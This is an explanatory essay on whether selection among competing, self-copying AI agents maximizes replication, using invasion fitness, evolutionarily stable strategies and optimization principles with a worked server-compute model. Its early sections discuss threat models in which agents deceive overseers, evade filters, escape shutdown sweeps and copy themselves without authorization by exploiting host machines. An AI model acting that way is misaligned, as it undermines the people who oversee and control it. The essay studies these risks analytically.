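# Invasion fitness and whether selection among competing AI agents maximizes anything

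## The claim that selection will produce AI agents that maximize replication

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ in traits they pass on and some of those traits lead to more surviving copies than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it doesn't depend on DNA, and people have long wondered how it would affect machines. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace this speculation back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world.

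The current version of the claim concerns AI agents, computer programs that carry out tasks with some independence from the people who run them. Because agents are software, they are easy to copy, and an agent with access to a server may be able to copy itself. If many kinds of agent compete for hardware, money or users, the kinds that replicate best should crowd out the rest. A more alarming conclusion is that the survivors will be replication-maximizing agents, meaning agents whose own goal is to have as many copies or descendants as possible. Whether selection would produce such agents depends partly on what it maximizes, if anything. Evolutionary theorists study that question using invasion fitness, the growth rate of a new type while it is still rare among the established ones.

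### Replication, heredity, variation and selection

Replication means making copies. Heredity means that a copy resembles its original more than it resembles a random member of the population. A copy of an AI agent may inherit the model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), the agent's starting instructions, its stored memory or its tools. Variation means that the agents are not all alike. Differences may come from copying errors, from engineers, or from agents that rewrite their own instructions. Selection happens when such differences cause some agents to leave more copies than others.

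An invented example shows the four at work. One hundred agents run on rented servers. Ninety are type A and ten are type B, where a type is all the agents that share the same heritable traits. Each type A agent makes two copies of itself in a week, before its lease runs out. Type B agents find cheaper servers and make three copies each. A week later there are 180 agents of type A and 30 of type B, so B's share has risen from 10 percent to about 14 percent. This happens without anyone choosing B, and no agent has to know or care that its type is spreading.

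Without heredity, the advantage would disappear every week, because copies of a B agent would be no better than other agents at finding cheap servers. Without variation, the population could grow but would not evolve. Boudry and Friederich give the example of most computer viruses. Some spread much further than others, but they do not mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

### From unequal copying to selfish traits

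Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: variation, heredity (which Hendrycks calls "retention") and differences in fitness. He argues that AI agents will meet all three. They will differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan. New agents will derive from old ones through customization, imitation or design by earlier agents. Users will adopt agents more widely if they are more accurate, cheaper or better liked.

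A successful design propagates when a rival company imitates it, so retention in this sense does not require an agent to copy itself or even to have offspring. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as its degree of propagation, and his examples include web browsers, which spread because people downloaded them. "Replication" in his argument therefore covers much that looks like ordinary commercial success.

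To show which traits selection will favour, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents different rules. One agent has the rule "don't break the law" and another has "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help it, and a company that insists on the stricter rule falls behind. He expects similar advantages for agents that deceive their overseers, gather power or make themselves hard to switch off. Evolution sometimes produces altruism through kinship or the exchange of favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either will protect people. Humans are not kin to AI systems, and once the systems far exceed human abilities, people will have little to offer them in return. He concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish.

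He defines "selfish" behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and AI systems "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to behave that way. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless can count as selfish on this definition, whatever goes on inside it. So he claims that traits which aid propagation will spread, not that agents will have propagation as their goal. He does not always keep to this distinction. He sets out to predict the "basic drives, goals, and values" of future agents, and he describes selfish agents as having no motivation to cooperate with humans. A motive is more than a pattern of behaviour, and Lewontin's three conditions do not cover motives.

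In an appendix, Hendrycks also argues that there are limits to how far selection will push the favoured traits. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that shares it with its offspring. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway goal, would not be very fit among rivals that lack this obsession.

### Who controls the copying

Hendrycks treats the difference between natural selection and a breeder's choices as minor. He says people choose AI systems under competitive pressure, and if they select for competitiveness, the result is easy to regard as natural selection. *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026), distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria of success and control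 reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The three argue that in ecosystems selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

One such system is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no person setting a score. According to Boudry's summary in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, parasites evolved there, then parasites of the parasites, with arms races between them. This can be explained without supposing that the programs wanted copies. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the similar example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts without any intelligence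 to speak of. Like Hendrycks, the three authors base their warning on which behaviours spread, so it does not require agents that aim at replication.

The institute's statement also argues that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it. If a shutdown sweep removes 99 of every 100 agents of one type and 90 of every 100 of another, the ratio of the second type to the first rises tenfold. The institute therefore wants human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

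Boudry and Friederich had already objected to Hendrycks on related grounds. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard those as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, traits pass from a few parents to their offspring and change in small steps. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from one another across lineages, replace whole designs at once and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do. The more foresight steers the process, the more it resembles domestication rather than evolution in the wild, and a breeder may select for docility. Success at being copied is then little evidence of aggression. Boudry's example is the poodle, whose genes spread because people liked fluffy dogs.

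Müller and colleagues reply that breeders of animals and plants selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have no bearing on whether people can control the organism. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what gives humans their advantage. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This example gives limited support, because a chess program can only play chess and cannot affect how many copies of it exist. His argument about openly available models is stronger. Thousands of users copy and modify these models to their own taste, which Müller and colleagues describe as an ecology and Boudry compares to the many breeders of medieval crops. But his comparison addresses only whether the selection is blind. If some users breed models to evade filters, as Müller and colleagues fear, the resulting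 agents could be hard to remove even though people chose every one of them.

The dispute reached PNAS in July 2026, after Boudry submitted a commentary arguing that the paper overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle and defended their claim that even breeding can go wrong. They argued that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that an AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that testing outward behaviour carries risks but notes that dog breeders worked this way for millennia. He rejects the argument about deception because, while false markings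 help a moth leave more offspring, nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, since users can abandon or recommend a model according to what it tells them. Still, the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

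No population of AI agents is known to copy itself and evolve without human direction. In their reply of 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues cite preprints in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host machines, but they add that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". So far, some AI systems have copied themselves without forming an evolving lineage (an agent and all its descendants), and others have evolved under human criteria. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result, but people chose the coding benchmarks that largely decide which agents have offspring. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS eight days after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed that regulators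 check deployed systems for the combination of autonomous copying, persistent heritable material, a source of variation, selection pressure and access to an outside environment.

### Four meanings of "selection maximizes replication"

Even if such a population existed, the claim that selection maximizes replication could mean at least four things: that average growth rises over time, that evolution ends at the type with the highest score on some fixed scale, that the total population becomes as large as possible, or that the survivors' goal is to copy themselves. These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one does not establish the others.

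Average growth rises in the server example if each type's replication rate stays constant. In the first week the 100 agents leave 2.1 copies each on average. In the second, if each A agent still leaves two copies and each B agent three, the 210 agents leave about 2.14 each, because more of them are B. But if servers become scarce as the agents multiply, each A agent might leave only one copy in the second week and each B agent one and a half. B's share would still climb, to 20 percent, while the average would fall to about 1.07. Anyone who claims that average growth rises has to show that the rates stay constant, or at least that crowding does not lower them faster than selection raises the average.

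A forecaster could predict which agent design would win if each type had a score that could be worked out in advance, such as the number of copies it makes in a week on empty hardware, and evolution always ended at the highest score. This requires the ranking to stay the same whatever other types are present. Hendrycks's definition of fitness does not supply such a score, because a system's degree of propagation is measured after the fact, in whatever environment the system happened to meet. His remark about the paperclip maker suggests that the ranking can change, since an agent's fitness there depends on what its rivals are like.

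A type of agent can spread by harming its competitors, so its success need not increase the total number of agents. Hendrycks uses lions to illustrate selfish behaviour. A male that kills cubs fathered by his rivals brings their mother back into breeding condition sooner and so leaves more cubs of his own, and Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. The habit spreads, but it seems unlikely to raise the number of lions. Agents that spent part of their hardware on sabotaging competitors might win in the same way and leave fewer agents running. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That is a claim about total consumption, and showing that one type outcompetes another does not establish it.

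The remaining meaning is that the surviving agents want copies of themselves. Boudry and Friederich open their paper with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". This comes close to a claim about goals, though survival is not the same as replication. Boudry later separated two senses of the word "goal". Evolved creatures have bundles of drives that hold across situations and come with an impulse toward self-preservation. Current AI systems, he says, have narrow targets that people programmed into them, though he allows that millions of rounds of selection in the wild could produce something like the drives of evolved creatures. Müller and colleagues' paper and the institute's statement give reasons to expect behaviours that aid copying, but neither they nor Hendrycks's three conditions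 give a reason to expect a desire to be copied. An argument for that would have to show that agents with such a desire arise, and that they outcopy agents that spread for some other reason, such as being useful to the people who run them. Where human buyers decide which agents to run, an open wish to multiply might well count against an agent.

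## Invasion fitness as growth when rare

Hendrycks's definition of fitness doesn't give forecasters a measure of success they can calculate in advance. Biologists, by contrast, had too many measures. Some ranked organisms by growth rate and others by lifetime number of offspring, and the two rankings often disagreed. In *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) argued that mathematical biologists had for years implicitly relied on a single idea, that whether a new type can spread depends on its growth rate while it is still rare. They defined fitness as that growth rate, now usually called invasion fitness.

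### The growth rate of a type in an environment

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, write fitness as ρ(X, E), the average exponential growth rate that a clone of type X would have if it multiplied in environment E for a very long time. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and copying. For a software agent, it includes the price of server time, the security filters and all the other agents on the same machines, including those of its own type. Sometimes one number is enough to describe E. A disease model in *Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms* (Kisdi and Geritz, 2016) takes two, because a strain's growth depends on the density of healthy hosts and the density of predators.

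The definition holds E fixed while the clone grows, although a growing clone would eventually change E. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann call this a "mental somersault" and justify it by considering a rare mutant among established residents. A resident is a type whose numbers have settled and which shapes the environment. A mutant is a new type, which may come from a copying error or an engineer's redesign. At first the mutant is too rare to affect E noticeably, so it grows in an environment that the residents alone have shaped.

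Because growth multiplies, the long-run rate has to be an average of logarithms. Suppose a type alternately triples in one week and shrinks to a quarter of its size in the next. The two factors average about 1.6, yet each fortnight leaves only three quarters of the population. Metz and colleagues (1992) calculate the rate by subtracting the logarithm of the starting population from the logarithm of the final population and dividing by the time elapsed. Here that gives −0.14 per week, which is negative because the population is declining. The method also works when individuals differ in age, size or location. A well-placed founder may give its lineage a head start, but the lineage's mix of ages and locations gradually stops depending on the founder. As long as the environment has no lasting trend, the long-run rate is then one fixed number, which mathematicians call the dominant Lyapunov exponent.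 Explicit formulas for it are rare when conditions fluctuate, and in those cases Metz and colleagues suggest estimating it from simulations.

### A fast and a slow copier on the same machines

Suppose two types of agent share a pool of machines, and every running agent uses the same amount of compute. Let C be the fraction of the compute that is free. An agent makes copies at a rate of aC per day, since a copy needs free compute to start on. It disappears at a rate of d per day, because its lease lapses or someone deletes it. The growth rate of its type is ρ = aC − d. Type F copies fast, with a = 2 and d = 0.5, and an F agent lasts two days on average. Type S copies slowly, with a = 1 and d = 0.1, and an S agent lasts ten days on average.

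On empty machines, where C = 1, F grows at 1.5 per day and S at 0.9, their intrinsic growth rates, usually written r. In three days, if crowding were still negligible, F would multiply about ninetyfold and S about fifteenfold. Anyone who tested the two designs on spare hardware would expect F to win.

But as the agents multiply, C falls and both types grow more slowly. Biologists call this density dependence, meaning that growth changes with the total number of competitors. F alone stops growing when 2C equals 0.5, which leaves a quarter of the compute free. S alone grows until only a tenth is free. In general, a resident lowers C to d/a.

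If a few S agents arrive on machines that F has filled, where C = 0.25, they copy at 0.25 per day and disappear at 0.1, so their number grows at 0.15 per day and doubles about every four and a half days. As they take up compute, C drops below 0.25, and F agents can no longer replace their losses. S can keep growing until C reaches 0.1. If a few F agents arrive on machines that S has filled, they copy at 0.2 per day and disappear at 0.5, so they decline at 0.3 per day. S therefore replaces F even though it copies more slowly, and F cannot come back.

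The two types grow equally fast when C is 0.4. F grows faster when more compute is free, and S when less is, so F's speed helps it only until it has filled most of the machines. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz had pointed out more generally that when a single food limits a stable population, and more food means more offspring, mutants that can persist on less food can always invade.

### Why established types have zero fitness

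F has zero long-run growth in the environment it creates, and so does S in its own. In symbols, ρ(X, E) = 0 whenever E is the environment that X produces as a resident. A resident population that neither multiplies without limit nor dies out must have a long-run growth rate of zero, however well or badly its members are designed. A mutant's growth rate can be positive or negative because the mutant did not create the environment it enters.

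This also holds when the residents' numbers vary. Suppose people use the machines heavily by day, so that C is 0.1 for twelve hours and 0.4 for the other twelve. F shrinks at a rate of 0.3 during the day and grows at 0.3 at night, which averages to zero. S holds steady during the day and grows at 0.3 at night, so its average growth rate is 0.15, the same as before. In this model, F breaks even only if C averages 0.25, and S's average growth rate depends on that same average, so the daily cycle doesn't affect whether S can invade.

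Numbers do need a ceiling, though. If the owners keep adding machines, the residents keep growing too, and a mutant gains ground only if it grows faster than they do. If the pool of compute grew at 0.3 per day (about 35 percent daily), F would keep pace with it by leaving C at 0.4, where S grows no faster than F. S would lose ground if the pool grew any faster. The pool might grow that fast for a while if agents were breaking into new machines, but no data-centre operator could sustain such growth for long.

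### The chance of dying out

A mutant with positive fitness can still disappear, because it begins as a single individual that may, by chance, leave no descendants. Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, take the exact result from the theory of branching processes, which describes populations whose members leave random numbers of descendants. A mutant has some chance of invading if and only if its fitness is positive.

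The chance is easy to work out for a single S agent among F residents. It copies at 0.25 per day and disappears at 0.1, so the first thing to happen to it is a copy with probability 5/7 and a loss with probability 2/7. Let q be the probability that its lineage eventually dies out. If the agent disappears first, the lineage is finished. If it copies first, there are two agents, and both of their lineages must die out, which has probability q². So

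q = 2/7 + (5/7)q².

This equation has two solutions, 0.4 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. S therefore has a 60 percent chance of invading, and if five S agents arrive separately, the chance that all five lineages fail is about 1 percent. For an F agent among S residents, the two fractions swap, so the solutions are 1 and 2.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so extinction is certain. A lineage that starts with one F agent includes, on average, fewer than two agents in its whole history.

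A mutant with zero invasion fitness is as likely to copy as to disappear, so the only solution for its extinction probability is 1. Its lineage may last a long time but will eventually die out. This is exactly true only if the resident population is infinitely large, as Metz and Geritz assume. In a finite population, a mutant that is neither better nor worse than the residents can take over by luck.

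Metz lists the growth rate of a rare type and its probability of invasion as two candidate definitions of fitness, and notes that they are connected, in the lecture slides *How should we define fitness for general ecological scenarios?*, which share their title with the 1992 article. In the example, the probability is the growth rate divided by the copying rate, 0.15/0.25, or 60 percent. The two measures always agree on whether a type can invade, but they can rank successful invaders differently. Among F residents, an agent with a = 1.5 and d = 0.225 would grow at 0.15 per day, as S does, but its lineage would have only a 40 percent chance of surviving because its members are copied and lost more quickly.

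### What the definition takes for granted

The residents must be numerous enough that the first mutants hardly affect the environment. Suppose the machines can hold 10,000 agents and F fills 7,500 of those places. Ten S agents then use a thousandth of the compute and reduce their own growth rate from 0.15 to about 0.149. If the machines could hold only 40 agents, F would fill 30 places and ten S agents would fill the rest, so none could copy and S would not grow at 0.15.

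They must also be well mixed. If every copy had to start on its parent's machine, S agents would soon compete mainly with other S agents, and the average amount of free compute across the pool would be a poor guide to their prospects. Metz and Geritz extend the definition to some cases of this kind by treating a machine, or a family of agents, as the individual and asking how quickly occupied machines give rise to others. Their extension requires only a period of roughly exponential growth early in the invasion. When individuals keep meeting the same few partners, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann use inclusive fitness instead, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives.

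Copying has to be nearly faithful. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, assume that individuals reproduce asexually and that offspring inherit their parent's traits, apart from rare mutations. Digital copies come close to this, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions may not pass on its type. If a fraction u of S's copies were of another type, S would grow among F residents at 0.25(1 − u) − 0.1 per day. S could still grow with up to 60 percent of its copies failing in this way, but only because its advantage over F is so large.

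Geritz and colleagues also assume that mutations arrive slowly enough for the residents to settle before the next one appears. At 0.15 per day, S needs about a month to multiply a hundredfold. If engineers released a new design every week, each would enter an unsettled environment, where its growth rate would be a poor guide to what happened later. Doulcier and co-authors (2020, *BioEssays*) go further and deny that fitness forecasts an organism's long-term evolutionary success, because comparisons of fitness break down once the environment changes irreversibly. Fitness does predict which type can spread now, among the current residents.

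### The best reply to its own environment

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a type that no available mutant can invade once it is established. The word "strategy" comes from game theory and implies no planning. To find an ESS, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann work out which type grows fastest in each environment, and then which environment each type creates as a resident. An ESS is a type that grows fastest in the environment it creates. They also ask whether evolution could reach the ESS from enough starting points to make it a plausible outcome, since a type can resist every invader and still be hard to reach.

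Suppose engineers can build agents with any copying speed a, and that the loss rate is d = 0.1a + 0.3(a − 1)², a formula that F and S both fit. The first term makes faster copiers lose more agents. The second adds losses for speeds far from 1, perhaps because security software catches fast agents and clean-up routines delete slow ones that look idle. Among F residents, with C at 0.25, an agent with speed 1.25 grows fastest, at about 0.17 per day. Once it is established, it pulls C down to 0.115, where the best speed is 1.025. When an agent of that speed is the resident, the best speed is almost exactly 1. S, whose speed is 1, is the best reply to its own environment and therefore the ESS.

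In S's environment, S has a growth rate of zero and every other speed has a negative growth rate, so S maximizes fitness there. The same is true of every ESS, and this is the only sense in which fitness is always maximized at the end of evolution. It is a weak sense because, as Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, an ESS usually maximizes success only in its own environment, so finding the ESS this way requires already knowing that environment. Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* that the fitness landscape, a graph of growth rate against trait value, changes with every successful invasion, so evolution is not a climb up a fixed hill. When F is the resident, the landscape has a peak of 0.17 at speed 1.25. After S takes over, the peak is zero, at speed 1.

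This also explains how evolutionary biologists can say both that evolution maximizes lifetime reproduction and that lifetime reproduction equals 1. Lifetime reproduction, written R0, is the average number of copies an individual makes before it disappears, and like growth it depends on the environment. In the example, R0 = aC/d. It is above 1 exactly when the growth rate is positive, below 1 exactly when it is negative, and equal to 1 for any resident, since each agent in a steady population leaves one replacement on average. Among F residents, F has an R0 of 1, but S has an R0 of 2.5 and can invade. Among S residents, S has an R0 of 1, while F has 0.4 and an agent of speed 1.5 has about 0.67. Each resident has an R0 of 1 in its own environment, but 1 is the highest value that any type achieves only when S is the resident.

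Metz, Mylius and Diekmann blame the confusion on notation that leaves out the environment, and they ask readers to include it. S has an R0 of 10 on empty machines but 1 on machines full of S agents, so two people could correctly report different values. According to Dieckmann and Ferrière, the same omission lay behind a long debate about whether r or R0 was the proper measure of fitness. On empty machines, F has the higher r (1.5 to 0.9), but S has the higher R0 (10 to 4). The agent with the higher R0 happens to win here, but whether any score from empty machines reliably predicts the winner depends on how crowding acts.

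In a constant environment, R0 can stand in for invasion fitness when only the sign of invasion fitness matters, but it doesn't measure how fast a mutant grows in number. For a mutant that differs little from the residents, Metz and Geritz approximate the growth rate by dividing the logarithm of R0 by the average age at which residents reproduce. Among F residents, that age is two days. An agent with speed 1.9 has an R0 of about 1.10 among them, so its estimated growth rate is 0.046 per day, close to the true value of 0.042. The estimate for S is 0.46 per day, three times too high, because S lives much longer than F.

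### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot shows which mutants can invade which residents. The resident's trait is on the horizontal axis and the mutant's trait is on the vertical axis. A plus marks each region where the mutant's fitness is positive, and a minus marks each region where it is negative. The table below does the same for four copying speeds, with growth rates per day in place of the signs.

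| Mutant's speed | Resident 0.8 | Resident 1 (S) | Resident 1.5 | Resident 2 (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (F) | −0.270 | −0.300 | −0.200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.053 | −0.075 | 0 | +0.150 |
| 1 (S) | +0.015 | 0 | +0.050 | +0.150 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.012 | +0.028 | +0.108 |

Geritz and colleagues read such a chart one column at a time, because each column holds the resident, and therefore the environment, fixed. The last column shows that every slower agent can invade F. The column for S has no positive entry, so S is an ESS. The zeros are where mutant and resident are the same type, and in a full plot they form a diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

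A mutant with speed y among residents with speed x grows at rate 0.3(y − x)(1/x − y). This rate is zero on the diagonal and on the curve y = 1/x, which cross where both speeds are 1. In the column at x = 2, the plus region runs from y = 0.5 to y = 2. It narrows as x falls toward 1, where it closes. Each invasion in a series is a vertical move from the diagonal to a mutant in the plus region, then a horizontal move back to the diagonal, because the mutant is now the resident. If the mutations are small, the path looks like a staircase leading to speed 1.

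The plot looks different when crowding acts differently. In the simplest example from Brännström and colleagues, each individual has a fixed birth rate, and all share a death rate that rises with total numbers. A mutant's fitness is then its own birth rate minus the resident's, so the plus region is everything above the diagonal, and birth rates increase without end. Adding mortality that rises steeply with an individual's birth rate produces a second line, which crosses the diagonal at a birth rate of about 2.3, where evolution stops.

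A plus shows that a mutant can spread, but not that it will replace the resident. That depends on whether the resident could recover if it became rare, which the sign at the point with the two roles swapped shows. S grows among F residents and F declines among S residents, so S replaces F. If both points had a plus, each type could invade the other and neither could eliminate the other. Kisdi and Geritz find such pairs by laying the plot over its mirror image and looking for overlapping plus regions. There are none for these agents, because the free share of compute is the only feature of the environment that they change, and the number of types that can coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of such features, barring exact ties.

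## When selection does maximize something

S beats F in the shared pool of machines because S can keep going when only a tenth of the compute is free, while F needs a quarter. Each figure is a type's loss rate divided by its copying speed, so it can be calculated in advance, and comparing these figures predicts the winner for any other pair of designs in that pool. Selection therefore does maximize something there. In a 1996 working paper, Metz and colleagues set out exactly when such a score exists, and they restated the result in a 2008 journal article. The condition is strict, and even where it holds, the quantity that selection maximizes depends on how crowding acts.

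### A score for the type and a number for the environment

An optimization principle is a score for each type, fixed in advance, such that evolution ends at the highest score whichever types are available. Metz and colleagues write the score as ψ(X). Their theorem is that a model has an optimization principle if and only if each environment also has a number, φ(E), such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign(ψ(X) + φ(E)).

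A type's growth rate ρ must be positive, zero or negative exactly when the sum ψ + φ on the right is, but the two can differ in size. In the compute model, ψ is −d/a and φ is C, the free fraction of the compute. F grows at 2C − 0.5 per day, and its sum is C − 0.25, which is half the growth rate and so always has the same sign.

Under this condition, each type has a fixed score, each environment has a threshold, and a type grows if its score is above the threshold. Crowding can raise the threshold but cannot change any type's score. The formula has to hold only in environments that some resident can create, since a mutant never meets any others.

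One half of the proof assumes the formula and shows that the score predicts which types can invade. Let X be the resident. Its growth rate is zero in the environment it creates, E_X, so φ(E_X) = −ψ(X). A mutant Y in that environment therefore has a growth rate with the same sign as ψ(Y) − ψ(X), so it can invade if and only if its score is higher than X's. The sign reverses when Y is the resident, so X cannot come back once Y has established itself. Among any collection of types, the one with the highest score can invade all the others, and none of them can invade it.

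The other half derives the formula from a score that identifies the right winner in every possible collection of types. Such a score must also work when only two types, X and Y, are available. If Y has the higher score, Y must be the ESS and X must not be, so Y grows among X residents and X declines among Y residents. If the scores are equal, neither type grows or declines among the other. For every pair, then, Y's growth rate among X residents has the same sign as ψ(Y) − ψ(X). Assigning the number −ψ(X) to the environment that X creates gives the formula. This assignment is consistent because two residents that create the same environment each have zero growth there, so they tie and have the same score.

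### Why the score must work for every set of types

The second half of the proof depends on the phrase "whichever types are available", since it restricts the available types to two. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that the definition would be empty without this phrase, because a theorist could find the ESS by some other method, draw any curve that peaks there and claim that evolution maximizes it.

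The agents with adjustable copying speeds are an example. When every speed is available, the ESS is speed 1, the speed of S. Suppose a forecaster scores each design by its growth rate among S residents, which is −0.3(a − 1)². This score correctly peaks at speed 1. But if engineers can build only agents of speed 0.6 and speed 1.5, the score is higher for 0.6 (−0.048 against −0.075), even though 1.5 wins. The faster agents keep growing until only 15 percent of the compute is free, while the slower ones stop growing at 18 percent. The ratio d/a predicts the winner correctly in this case and every other.

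Metz, Mylius and Diekmann's lecture slides *When does evolution Optimise?*, which share a title with their paper, distinguish an optimization principle from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that rises with every successful invasion in one particular model. Every optimization principle is a Lyapunov function, but the reverse is not true, because a Lyapunov function may depend on the exact list of types that the modeller allowed. An optimization principle is a property of the ecology and holds for any list of types, which is what a forecaster needs if nobody knows which designs will appear next.

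When an optimization principle exists, each successful mutant replaces the resident and raises the score, so no lineage can return to a type it has left behind, and two types with different scores cannot persist together. If mutations are small, evolution may still stop short of the highest score, because all the types within reach may score lower than the current one.

### The worst environment that any type can survive

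φ(E) measures the quality of the environment E for the individuals living in it. A resident X creates an environment of quality −ψ(X), so the resident with the highest score ψ(X) creates the environment with the lowest quality. If evolution always minimizes some measure of the environment, Metz and colleagues call that measure a pessimization principle, or Verelendung principle, from the German for impoverishment. They prove that a model has one if and only if it has an optimization principle. The proof is the same as before with the signs reversed. If evolution minimizes φ for every set of types, then it maximizes the score that gives each type −φ(E), where E is the environment that type creates.

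In the compute model, the measure of quality is free compute, and no available design can survive on less of it than S. Gyllenberg and colleagues write that when evolution has finished, "the worst attainable world remains", together with whatever can barely cope with it.

Metz and colleagues recognize two older rules of thumb as special cases. One is that evolution minimizes the availability of a limiting resource. The other is that it maximizes total population density, which holds if density harms every individual and the population affects individuals in no other way. Selection that raises density therefore makes life harder for each member.

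Their example of birds competing for nest sites shows how little the population may gain. Only birds with a site breed, and each produces M young. Adults and young are equally likely to survive the winter. The survivors get sites at random, and those left without one disappear. Suppose there are 100 sites and half the birds survive the winter. If M is 3, there are 400 birds in autumn and 200 in spring, so half of them get a site. A mutant with an M of 5 multiplies by 1.5 a year among these residents. Once it has taken over, 300 birds compete in spring and only a third get a site. The number of breeding birds stays at 100 throughout.

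An optimization principle can exist even when its matching measure of environmental quality has no usable formula. Suppose that losing birds survive to try again the next year and that winter survival varies. Producing more young still helps in every environment, so M remains an optimization principle. The theorem guarantees that a matching measure of environmental quality exists, but Metz and colleagues say it is clearly impossible to write it down explicitly.

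### When selection maximizes r or R0

People who say that selection maximizes replication usually mean either the intrinsic growth rate, r, or lifetime reproduction, R0. F has the higher r (1.5 per day against 0.9 for S), but S has the higher R0 on empty machines.

Either quantity can be an optimization principle, but only under further conditions. The environment must settle to a constant state, because r and R0 have no meaning otherwise. In addition, Metz and colleagues show that selection "just maximizes" r, with no need to say where anyone measured it, if and only if r can be written as

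r(X, E) = α(r(X, E₀), E),

where E₀ is any fixed environment and α is a function that increases with its first argument. In words, every environment that a resident can create must rank the types by r in the same order. The condition for R0 is the same with the logarithm of R0 in place of r.

Selection maximizes r when crowding adds the same loss rate to every type. Suppose the owners of the machines keep compute plentiful and control numbers by deleting agents at random, more often as the total rises. Copying continues at full speed, and deletion lowers every type's growth rate by the same amount. If F is the resident, its population grows until the deletion rate reaches 1.5 per agent per day. A few S agents that arrive then grow at 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 per day and die out. If S is the resident, the deletion rate settles at 0.9, so F agents that arrive grow at 1.5 − 0.9 = +0.6 per day and replace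 S.

In the original model, crowding reduced free compute and S replaced F. In that model, R0 equals C times a/d, so a shortage of compute cuts every type's R0 by the same factor and never changes how the types rank. More generally, Metz and colleagues show that selection maximizes R0 whenever the trait and the environment affect separate stages of life.

Each quantity fails to predict the winner under the other kind of crowding. When compute is the limit, the ranking by r reverses once less than 40 percent of compute is free. When random deletion is the limit, S has the higher R0 only while deletion removes less than 0.3 of each type per day. Above that rate F has the higher R0, and either type, as the resident, pushes deletion far above that rate. The same two types therefore have opposite winners in the two models. The claim that selection maximizes replication doesn't identify a quantity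 until someone specifies how crowding feeds back on growth.

The deletions must be indiscriminate. In the textbook account of selection for a high r, a population spends its time recovering from catastrophes, but Gyllenberg and colleagues complain that textbooks generally leave out the requirement that the catastrophes kill all types alike. A shutdown sweep that some types escape more often than others would not meet this requirement.

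Real machines would probably combine the two kinds of crowding. Let n be the fraction of the machines in use, so that 1 − n is free, and let random deletion rise in proportion to n, up to a rate of m per day when the machines are full. A type then grows at a(1 − n) − d − mn and settles at

n = (a − d)/(a + m).

The type that fills the larger fraction wins. Without deletion, S fills 90 percent and F 75 percent, so S wins. At a deletion rate m of 0.5, both fill 60 percent and neither can displace the other. At m = 1, F fills 50 percent and S 45 percent, so F wins. The fraction filled ranks types as R0 does when there is no deletion and as r does when deletion is very strong, but at intermediate rates it is equivalent to neither. An owner who raised the deletion rate from 0 to 1 would therefore change the winner from S to F without changing either design.

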